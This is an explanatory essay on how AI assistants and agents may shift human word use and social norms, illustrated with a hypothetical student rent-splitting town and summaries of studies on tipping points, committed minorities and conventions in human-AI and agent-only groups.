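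Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have since tried to supply the missing estimate of how word use would have changed without ChatGPT. For a version of the paper that covers podcasts up to April 2026, they transcribed 824,634 episodes that a classifier had judged unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found a weighted mix of words that it neither favours nor avoids, whose combined use had matched that word's use over time before ChatGPT's release. They used the mix's use after the release to estimate how the word's use would have changed without ChatGPT.

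Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than the level estimated from other words, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin. In sports podcasts, "delve" did not rise. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, the most favoured words showed no comparable jump. These results are much better evidence that ChatGPT caused the change than a before-and-after comparison would be, but they still depend on the other words being a good guide to what would have happened without it.

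Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot named each object with one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. The players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described nine new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58 per cent of cases and the alternative in 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the words were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference, but the test came minutes after the game, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months.

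On the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above the estimate, but "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below it in most categories. By then newspapers and social media had made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI text, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers began to avoid the word once they recognised it. If so, this kind of influence depends partly on people not noticing it.

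Neither group of researchers measured attitudes or beliefs about others. A person can start saying "delve" without changing what they approve of. The rent assistant's wording could matter more if it carried a judgement, for instance by always calling equal shares "the standard split" and payment by room size "the measuring method". A student who picked up those labels would tell others which rule was normal every time they used them. The speech studies make it plausible that students would pick up the labels, but not that the norm would change as a result.

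### One adviser for the whole town

Students got wrong advice about rent long before chatbots existed, but an AI assistant's mistakes reach many people at once and shift their beliefs in the same direction.

Suppose 1,000 new students each ask a different older student how people in the town split the rent, and each older student has a 30 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer, independently of the rest. The number of newcomers misled will average 300 and almost always fall between 260 and 340. Now suppose all 1,000 ask the same assistant, which also has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this town but gives everyone the same answer. The average is still 300, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

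The same difference appears when people combine several opinions. Let each adviser's estimate of the acceptance share be off by an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors. The average of *n* estimates then has an error with variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the mean squared error shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ², however large *n* is. For example, if a typical adviser is off by 20 percentage points, the average of 25 independent advisers will typically be off by 4 points. With a correlation of 0.3, roughly the lowest that Strimling and colleagues found between two models' errors, it will be off by about 11. Asking the same model repeatedly is worse than asking different ones, because averaging reduces the random variation among its answers but not any bias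 they share.

Human advisers' mistakes are also correlated. Most of the men in Riyadh erred in the same direction, which is how pluralistic ignorance survives. But students in towns a hundred miles apart may hold different mistaken beliefs, while a widely used assistant can give both groups the same one. It also makes mistakes harder to catch by comparing notes. Two flatmates who have heard different things about the local custom will notice the difference when they talk. If both have asked the same assistant, they will agree, and each will take the other's agreement as confirmation.

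A central source can also influence people who never use it. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of speakers who copy one another, with one source that always used the same word. When they placed that source at a hub with many connections, the word spread much further than when an ordinary speaker was equally persistent, and it reached speakers with no direct link to the hub. The simulation illustrates how this could happen, but it does not measure any real population.

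### From a familiar phrase to a norm

Liapis and Panagopoulos hypothesize that machine-generated phrases can become part of how a community talks if people repeatedly adopt and circulate them, and that under some conditions the phrases become norms. They call this process *recursive semantic normalization*. Their paper is conceptual and has no new data, but others could test its claims.

A phrase written by an AI system has an effect only if people adopt it and keep using it. Institutions that write the phrase into a template or a set of rules therefore matter more than people who use it once. For example, if a university housing office copied an AI assistant's wording into its model flat agreement, students would keep seeing that wording for years. Many people also choose from the suggestions of the same few models, so their choices push the language in the same direction.

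Small effects can also add up. Suppose that each month the assistant's standard phrases replace 2 per cent of what students say about rent, and that nothing counteracts the change. After three years, the gap between how the students and the assistant talk about rent would have shrunk by about half (0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.48), although no single month would have looked unusual. The decline of "delve" shows that something may well counteract such a change in practice.

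A model can also help maintain a custom without changing it. If the assistant correctly tells students that people in town split rent by room size, comparing current and past practice will show no effect, even if most students now learn the custom from the assistant. Detecting the assistant's role would require records of where students learned the custom.

Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that a common phrase has become a norm: people correct those who depart from it, they expect one another to use it, and it appears in written rules. These signs would apply equally to a way of splitting rent. The table below lists the levels at which they suggest looking for evidence, with examples from the rent town.

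| Level | Possible change in the rent town | Evidence so far | What would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Students say "standard split" more often | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English | No break with earlier trends, or an equal break where few people use AI |
| Stock phrases and templates | Flat agreements start to read alike | Emerging | Texts become alike only where AI helped to write them |
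| Framing and argument | Students argue about rent per person, not per square metre | Experiments, mostly within one session | Effects that disappear after the session |
| Concepts | "Fair share" comes to mean an equal share | None yet | Concepts stay the same despite heavy use of AI |
| Signs of a norm | Flatmates object when someone proposes paying by size | None that is systematic | Phrases become common but nobody expects or enforces them |

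The evidence is therefore strongest for changes in the words people use, which matter least. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that their account would be shallow if AI's effects stopped there, and that it would fail if the changes began before people adopted AI. Their account is a reasonable hypothesis about language on present evidence, but it has not been tested for norms.

### From many changed minds to a changed norm

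None of these studies followed a group until one of its norms changed. The Saudi experiment came closest, since it corrected normative expectations and changed what people did. But it informed only half the men in each session, and did so privately. A man who had seen the chart knew that his neighbours approved of women working, but not whether they knew it too. Neighbours who still expected disapproval might go on acting as if they disapproved too. There was also no clear rise in the share of wives working outside the home, which was the behaviour neighbours could see.

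The gap is wider for AI because Jakesch and colleagues measured people's own attitudes and Yakura and colleagues measured their choice of words, but neither measured what people expect of one another. Under Bicchieri's definition, a town stops following its norm when enough people change those expectations. Liapis and Panagopoulos list surveys of them among the studies still needed. Until someone carries out these surveys, the claim that an assistant can shift a group's normative expectations rests mainly on analogy with charts, employers and courts.

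Even if an assistant reliably changed individual beliefs, that would not show how many people must use it to change the norm. Suppose that every student who uses the assistant comes to believe in equal shares, that nobody else does, and that each flat of three goes with its majority. If three students in ten use the assistant and they are spread at random, about 22 per cent of flats will have a majority for equal shares. If eight in ten use it, about 90 per cent will. In the remaining flats, any student who believed the assistant will find that both flatmates disagree, and may conclude that it was wrong. The effect on each user is the same in both cases, but the room-size split remains the usual arrangement in the first and nearly disappears in the second.

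## How a minority or a public announcement tips a group into a new norm

An assistant can also influence students who never use it. They will hear how other flats have settled the rent, and some will follow once enough others have switched. The change could die out, stop partway or spread to the whole town, depending on how many others each student has to see switch before joining in.

### Thresholds and cascades

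In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a *threshold*, the share of a group that must already have acted before that person will act too. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if no one else has.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

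1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone.
2. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in.
3. The person with threshold 2 sees two rioters and joins in, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. It is therefore risky to infer what a group's members want from what the group does.

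The same reasoning works for any set of thresholds. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)].

If 60 per cent of the group have joined so far, everyone whose threshold is 60 per cent or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when *F*(*r*), the share of people whose threshold is *r* or less, equals *r*, the share who have already joined, because everyone still waiting has a threshold higher than *r*.

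In the rent town, a student's threshold is the share of other students who must have switched to equal shares before that student will. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, fewer than 1 per cent of students ever switch. If it is 15 points, almost everyone switches within seven steps, because more students are willing to switch early. No one could distinguish these two cases using a survey that reported only the average threshold.

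Real groups may be less fragile than Granovetter's crowd. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do makes the outcome less sensitive to their exact thresholds. In the second crowd, for example, the riot would restart if one of the two people with a threshold of 2 joined in by mistake.

### A committed minority in a naming game

Estimates of the size of minority needed to overturn a convention used to range from 10 per cent of a group, in simulations of language, to nearly 40 per cent, in observational work on gender conventions. Observation could not settle the question, because answering it requires varying the size of the minority while keeping everything else the same.

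In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues did this with 194 people recruited online and randomly assigned to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both a picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. The picture stayed the same throughout. Players gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They saw what their partner had typed, but didn't know who the partner was or how many people were in the group.

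Every group settled on a single name. Confederates of the researchers, who had been in the group all along, then typed a different name, such as "Mary", until the game ended. They formed a *committed minority*, meaning members who follow an alternative convention whatever others do.

In five of the groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent and failed to establish the new name. On average, only 6 per cent of the other players were using it in the final round. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and 72 to 100 per cent of the other players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

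The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the tipping threshold in this game lies between the two. Only ten groups were tested, but the results fit the model the researchers had used to predict them. In that model, each person remembers the names from their last *M* encounters and uses whichever was most common. With *M* set at 12, the model correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the players' choices, and the model's threshold for large groups is 24.2 per cent.

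People who remember more encounters are less likely to be misled by a chance run of the new name. Suppose that a quarter of the group uses the new name and nobody else has switched yet. Someone who decides based on their last 4 encounters has about a 5 per cent chance of having met the new name in at least 3 of them. For someone who uses their last 12, the chance of having met it in at least 7 is about 1.4 per cent. Each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common. If the minority is large enough, people switch faster than they switch back, and the old name disappears. If the minority is too small, those who switched meet the old name again and return to it, as they did in the experiment.

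In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the minority needed to tip a group rises from a little more than 10 per cent when people remember 4 encounters to 40 per cent when they remember 100. Less than 10 per cent is enough if people like the new convention twice as much as the old one. The researchers warn that 25 per cent "is not expected to be a universal value". *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), another simulation paper, also cites a survey of the field which found that thresholds are sensitive to structural and cognitive factors.

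The university town may have a lower threshold than most places, because first-year students have seen very few flats and have little to weigh against whatever they see first. But the students who believe the assistant are not a committed minority like the confederates, who kept typing "Mary" even when it lost them money. A student who wants equal shares may give way as soon as two flatmates object, so an assistant could persuade well over a quarter of the students and still not change the norm.

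### Announcements that everyone hears

A group can also change its convention without a minority leading the way. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021) gives the example of Sweden, where on 3 September 1967 all traffic had to stop at 04:50, move from the left side of the road to the right, and set off again at 05:00. Swedes have driven on the right ever since. Everyone knew about the change in advance and knew that everyone else did, so no driver had to switch first.

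Efferson regards changing the side of the road people drive on as an unusually easy case. Drivers care only about being on the same side as other drivers, and this preference is shared by all of them and stable over time. With most norms, some people do better under the old norm and others under the new one, and their views change at different times.

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) built these complications into a game. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each round, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so every society settled on blue. Then, in every round, each person who still preferred blue had a 10 per cent chance of starting to earn more from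 green. If two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had made the rarer choice, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

The point at which a society should tip follows from these incentives. Let *b* be the net benefit of choosing the colour one now prefers, *p* the maximum penalty and *q* the share of people choosing green. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share of people who choose the other colour. Someone who picks green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then pays *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)². Someone who picks blue can expect to pay *pq*². The difference between the two is *p*(1 − 2*q*), and a person who prefers green gains by choosing it once *b* is larger than that, which means once

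*q* > 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

The right-hand side is the *tipping threshold*. Once the share of people departing from the norm exceeds it, the rest follow. The threshold is 43 per cent when *b* is 14 per cent of *p*, and falls to 30 per cent when *b* is 40 per cent of *p*.

Some people have to switch before the threshold is reached, and they lose by doing so. Andreoni and colleagues suppose that people differ in how many rounds sooner they think the change would come if they switched, a number written γ. A person's own threshold is then 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*. When the tipping threshold is 43 per cent, only someone who expects to bring the change forward by more than six rounds will go first. When it is 30 per cent, one and a half rounds is enough. With the spread of γ that best fits the experimental data, about one person in a hundred would go first at the 43 per cent threshold, and more than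 half would at 30 per cent. The model therefore predicts a sharp break at a tipping threshold of about 35 per cent, with societies below it changing and those above it staying as they are.

The researchers ran nine versions of the game, with six societies in each.

| Version of the game | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
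| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Societies of 10 people | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Reward for leading a change | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four versions. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, the share choosing green in the baseline version never rose above 20 per cent, even though nearly everyone eventually preferred it.

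In the poll, members of a society said which colour they preferred, and everyone immediately saw the result. In the public information version, the instructions told participants what people had preferred at each stage in other societies that had played the game. Neither version changed anyone's payoffs, and the researchers planted no committed minority. Nine of these twelve societies changed their norm according to the working paper, or ten according to the VoxEU summary. Making opinion visible was therefore enough to tip most groups that would otherwise have stayed with a norm their members no longer wanted.

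The poll probably worked mainly by changing what participants expected others to do, more than by correcting pluralistic ignorance. Participants in every version knew how quickly preferences were changing, so by round 14 they could have worked out that about three quarters of their society preferred green. Some may not have made the calculation, and the poll may have informed them. But a person who knows that most people want green can still fear that nobody will act on it. After a public poll, each person also knows that everyone else has seen the same figures and has less reason to wait. Andreoni and colleagues describe both versions as helping societies to coordinate their expectations.

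News about behaviour and news about preferences had different effects. When participants learned immediately what others had chosen, fewer of them tried to start a change than in the baseline version, apparently because they saw that most people were still choosing blue. Similarly, if most students pay rent by room size but privately think it petty, the rent assistant will help preserve the custom if it accurately reports how students split the rent, but could help end it if it accurately reports what they would prefer.

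Participants also made change harder when they could choose the penalty, because they set it high and raised it over time. Those who still preferred blue wanted to deter others from deviating, and those who had come to prefer green wanted to avoid losses from a disorderly transition. Participants who had just lost money through a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty. Five of the six societies kept a norm that nearly everyone would have been better off without.

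### Private answers and public ones

The poll was public, unlike the chart that Bursztyn and colleagues showed to Saudi men and unlike most answers from an AI assistant. Private answers could change what many students think their peers believe without making anyone confident that others will act differently.

An assistant's answers could work more like a public announcement if students knew that nearly everyone in the town used the same assistant. A student who read that local flatmates now prefer equal shares could then assume that the others had read it too. No experiment described here tested this, and the information in the poll was true. But in the threshold model, people respond to the share of others they *believe* have left the norm, so a false figure could work just as well if everyone accepted it.

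In the flat with three rooms, equal shares save the student in the largest room 80 a month and the one in the middle room 20, while the one in the smallest room pays 100 more. Suppose that the quarrels and ill will from being at odds with the whole town over the rent would be as bad for any of them as losing 400 a month. The formula then gives thresholds of 40 per cent for the student in the largest room, 47.5 per cent for the one in the middle room, and 62.5 per cent for the one in the smallest room, whose *b* is −100.

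Suppose a third of the town's students live in each kind of room, and all of them pay by room size at first. If everyone comes to believe that 45 per cent of students have switched to equal shares, only those in the largest rooms will switch. They make up a third of the students, which is below their own threshold, so they switch back when they find out. If everyone believes that 50 per cent have switched, the students in the middle rooms switch too. Two thirds have then switched, which is enough for the students in the smallest rooms to follow, even though equal shares leave them worse off. With these invented numbers, a difference of five percentage points in the reported figure determines which norm the town ends up with.

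### Groups that do not tip

In the naming game, nobody had a reason to prefer one name to another. *The promise and the peril of using social influence* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) examines what happens when people do have such reasons. It uses mathematical models and simulations based on field research into female genital cutting. Where cutting is common, families often want to do what other families do so that their daughters can marry, but they differ in how they view the practice itself. Depending on how these views are distributed, a population may have no tipping point, even if every family would follow a large enough majority.

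In these models, an intervention makes some people support the new behaviour unconditionally. Its effect on everyone else depends partly on which people it reaches. Imagine ten students who pay by room size. Each would switch to equal shares once enough of the others had switched, and the numbers they require are 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. An assistant persuades three of them to switch permanently, whatever the others do.

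- If it persuades the three most willing, those with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, the next student is waiting for five and the change stops at three.
- If it persuades the three most reluctant, with thresholds of 8, 9 and 9, the willing ones join at once. That makes six, and the other four follow.
- If it persuades a mixture, such as those with thresholds of 2, 6 and 9, all ten end up switching as well.

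Campaigns against cutting have traditionally worked with people who already favoured abandoning it, which Efferson and colleagues consider probably the worst strategy for getting others to follow. The most reluctant people would be the best ones to convert, but they are also the least likely to respond, as a field experiment in 122 communities in Sudan found. When the models account for this reluctance and for people's tendency to associate with others who share their views, targeting a random sample gives the most reliable results. By far the biggest influence is how willing people were to change before the intervention. If most were strongly opposed, few followed, whoever the intervention targeted.

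The effect of an assistant would therefore depend on who believes it. Students in the largest rooms have the most to gain from equal shares, and they may be the most ready to accept that equal shares are fair. The change would be more likely to spread if nearly every student used the assistant and some of each kind believed it, because the believers would then be closer to a random sample than if it convinced only the students in the largest rooms.

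Group identity can prevent tipping even when the incentives favour it. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran an experiment around the 2020 federal elections in the United States. Participants earned money by coordinating their choices. After they had established a norm, the researchers changed the incentives to favour a different one. Some groups chose between neutral labels, and others between partisan images that did not affect the payoffs. The groups with neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm, while those with partisan images continued to disagree and lost money as a result.

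A public announcement can strengthen the norm it is meant to end. Efferson and colleagues describe how a council of local men banned female genital cutting in the Meru district of Kenya in 1956. The council had a reputation as a tool of the colonial authorities. Over the next three years thousands of people defied the ban, and some girls cut one another with razor blades. In the models, too, if one group defines itself against another, persuading the first to abandon a practice can give the second a reason to keep it. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) concludes that the same intervention on environmental norms can tip one population, barely affect another and cause a backlash in a third.

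Most students probably don't see how they split the rent as a matter of identity. It could become one if, say, local students paid by room size, foreign students paid equal shares, and each group took pride in the difference.

### What paid games leave out

The experiments are good evidence about cause and effect. Centola and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and chose the size of each minority, so the groups that changed were probably not more open to change from the start. Andreoni and colleagues found that their own model correctly predicts the outcome in all ten naming groups. Results from two quite different games therefore support the idea that small differences in numbers or incentives can decide whether a whole group changes.

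These experiments are weaker evidence about norms that people care about. A player who typed "Mary" cost their partner 10 cents, but nobody thought it wrong to call the face Mary. In Bicchieri's terms, the players had empirical expectations but hardly any normative ones, so they overturned a convention in the narrow sense, not a social norm. The colour game comes nearer to a social norm because choosing the unusual colour hurt other people and, in one version, participants decided how heavily to punish it. Even so, the participants' preferences came from a payment schedule that the researchers could change at will, not from beliefs they had grown up with.

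Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), a review of research on changing norms in developing countries, divides what people get from an action into its intrinsic value, its material payoff and its social side. Paid games control the material payoff and imitate part of the social side, but they mostly leave out intrinsic value. Centola and colleagues accept that emotional attachment to an established behaviour can create resistance their game did not include. In simulations where they made players favour the old convention, a committed minority could still overturn it and needed to be only slightly larger. But these simulations treat attachment as a somewhat better payoff, which may not accurately describe someone who thinks the alternative is wrong.

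Other features of the games could bias the results in either direction. The players were strangers who could not talk, whereas flatmates can explain themselves, bargain or agree to try equal shares for a term, which might make change easier. The colour game lasted less than 75 minutes and paid about 36 dollars on average, so nobody had much to lose. Neither experiment measured what participants thought people ought to do, so neither can show whether a norm ended by Brennan and colleagues' definition.

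So neither the 25 per cent figure nor the 35 per cent figure can be carried over to the rent town. The order of the results is more likely to hold there, so groups should change more readily when the benefit is larger, the penalty is smaller and support for change is public, provided that their members don't treat the old norm as part of who they are.

In both games, change without an announcement also depended on people who persisted at their own expense. Most of those who started a change in the colour game would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in societies where the change succeeded. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming than the others. Such people are scarce, but software can hold to a convention indefinitely without losing earnings. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measures how many committed members it takes to overturn a convention in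 a population of AI agents.

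## What happens to conventions when AI agents join the group

An AI system can take part in a convention as well as advise the people who follow it. Suppose some students in the town let AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, write to prospective flatmates and settle the rent. Other students would then receive proposals from agents as well as people, and might infer the local custom from both. Many of the agents would run on the same model, so their proposals would probably be more alike than the students' own.

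### Groups of people and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 players. The people came from universities in China, and the agents ran on a language model. In each of 40 rounds, every player wrote one English sentence describing the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. The software paired the players at random and showed each player their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. Higher scores earned the people more money. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group.

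The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between all the players' sentences in the last round, on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

| Agents in the group | People in the group | Consensus in the last round | Share of all possible pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 46% |
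| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | 52% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 39% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, depending on the number of agents in the group. With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group did and settled on human wording, such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve, agreement fell well below the all-human level. With eighteen, agreement recovered, but the group now used the agents' wording, such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The researchers had a language model rate how far each description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen.

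Part of this pattern comes from how the measure works. With eighteen agents, 55 per cent of possible pairs consist of two agents and only 5 per cent of two people. The agents' sentences were already alike before the game began, so the average could have been high even if the people had kept their own wording. But in every group where at least a third of the players were agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards the people's.

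The agents also contributed more than their share of the words that lasted. For each word used in all of the last five rounds, Chen and colleagues compared how often agents and people had used it soon after it first appeared. They adjusted for the number of each in the group, so a score of 50 per cent means that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7 per cent, meaning the average agent used these words about one and a half times as often as the average person. In that group, agents scored only about 36 per cent on a similar measure for the ideas behind the words, such as seeing the figure as an animal, so people had more influence over the ideas. The agents' score for ideas reached 100 per cent when there were eighteen of them.

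After the game, people in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the description their group had settled on than people in the group with three agents did. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, but the researchers report no measure of what these people thought the others preferred, so people may simply have compromised to get the payoff.

### Why the agents' wording prevailed

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the agents starting with similar wording, because they shared a model, and changing little from round to round. People varied more at the start and adopted more of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds.

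With random pairing, a person in the group with eighteen agents would meet an agent in about 31 of the 40 rounds and another person in about nine. Most of the agents would suggest similar descriptions, so a person who wanted a higher score had good reason to copy them. The agents didn't have to argue for their descriptions, which makes this kind of influence different from one-to-one persuasion.

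The researchers tested this explanation by changing the agents' instructions in groups where a third of the players were agents. When they told the agents to keep to their own wording, consensus fell by a further 9.6 per cent, and the agents' influence over ideas more than doubled relative to their influence over words. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, consensus did not change significantly, but the agents' relative influence over ideas fell by 43 per cent. With a smaller version of the model, whose wording was less consistent, consensus was 0.725 instead of 0.534, so even the finding that a one-third share of agents disrupts agreement depends on the model.

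People were also less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, by about half a point on a five-point scale in a questionnaire after the game. They were more willing to adopt sentences close to the group's average. In the group with eighteen agents, people were instead more willing to adopt sentences they thought an AI had written, but that group had only six people.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that agents can redirect a group's wording than for the three regimes. Judging by the numbers of participants, the researchers appear to have run only one group at each share of agents. A chance event early on could affect the rest of a group's 40 rounds, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance. All the groups described the same figure, and all the agents were Qwen2.5-VL models.

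A study with another model supports the idea that people and agents find it hard to settle on shared wording. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing tangrams so that the partner could pick the right one out of ten. Between the first and last fifths of the game, human pairs improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct, and pairs of GPT-5 agents from 56 to 99 per cent. Mixed pairs started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70. Human pairs mostly described the figures by analogy, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 pairs mostly used geometry or a mixture of the two. Telling GPT-5 to write short analogies improved the mixed pairs' results but didn't close the gap with human pairs. These results fit the low agreement that Chen and colleagues found in evenly mixed groups, but the study didn't test what happens when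 agents are in the majority.

### Whether it matters that a member is an AI

Agents would have less effect on human norms if people ignored agents' behavior when judging what is normal. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested whether people behave differently when they think one member of their group is an AI. Each group consisted of three people and a simple program, which the researchers described to some groups as human and to others as an AI.

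In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The software multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player who put in one token therefore got back only 0.375 of a token, although the group gained half a token. After each round, players saw the total but not who had given what.

The 236 participants gave almost the same amount whichever label the program had. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, and this pattern was the same under both labels.

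Mutzner and colleagues also measured empirical and normative expectations. The median estimate of what others had given was about 41 tokens, which was accurate, and the median estimate of what others thought one should give was about 46. Neither differed noticeably between the two labels. People who thought they were playing with an AI said they had adjusted slightly less to the group's expectations, but this was one of several survey questions, and none of the others about the group showed a difference.

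The program's behaviour made no detectable difference either. People gave similar amounts whether the program always gave everything, matched the group's previous average, or gave nothing. So in this experiment, calling one member an AI did not weaken the cooperative norm, and the agent apparently could not change it.

People who see only a total cannot treat the AI's contribution differently from anyone else's, but people paired with an AI can. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review evidence of a "machine penalty", where people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners learned that they were bots. Prospective flatmates usually know who proposed which split.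 If they also knew that an agent had written a proposal, they might give it less weight as evidence of what local students think.

An AI system can also affect how people treat one another without being a member of the group. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate with each other. Automatic steering assistance made them less likely to return each other's concessions, and the effect continued after the researchers switched the assistance off. Students whose agents handle every disagreement about rent might likewise get out of the habit of giving way in return. But Yasseri and colleagues warn that a habit carried over from one encounter to the next becomes a norm only with shared expectations and reinforcement across many encounters.

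### Conventions among agents alone

Researchers know more about groups made up only of AI agents than about mixed groups, because they can run the agent-only groups many times. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language models played a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues used with people. In each encounter, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five encounters. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its points but did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

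The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. With each model, whole populations came to use a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

If the letters were interchangeable, each should have won about equally often, but some won far more often than others. In some cases the individual agents already preferred the winning letter, but a group could also develop a preference that its members did not have at the start. The researchers showed how this happened with Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M:

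1. In their first encounter, agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half.
2. In their second encounter, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched from one that had not. M's overall share was 48.7 per cent, so there was still no significant preference.
3. In their third encounter, M's share rose to 56.3 per cent, because the agents did not treat the two letters alike. An agent that had failed with M and then failed with Q chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

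M was then more likely to produce matches, which led more agents to choose it. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this preference. Likewise, a developer might find that a rent agent proposes equal shares as often as payment by room size, but copies of it that negotiated with one another could come to favour one of the two.

Interaction between agents can even reverse a preference. City St George's, University of London, describes later work by the same group in which agents chose between the words "straight" and "gay". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but populations of six or more moved towards "gay".

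### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions arose spontaneously. Language models were probably trained on the research on coordination games, so they may recognise the game and reproduce its known result. In that case, the experiment would show only what was in their training data.

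Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether these resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most recognised a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Disguising the letters would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the software makes agents discard other options after a match, so it is trivial that they repeat the successful letter.

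In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the discarding rule is a standard part of the naming game. The rule explains how two agents come to agree, but not how pairs that have agreed on different letters all end up with the same one. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. If agents in a population kept their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would keep different letters, which would prevent general agreement.

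The reply also cites two results that a memorised outcome would not explain. Groups developed preferences that individual agents lacked, and these preferences differed between models. A committed minority could also overturn the letter a group had settled on, whereas a model merely acting out convergence should have kept using that letter.

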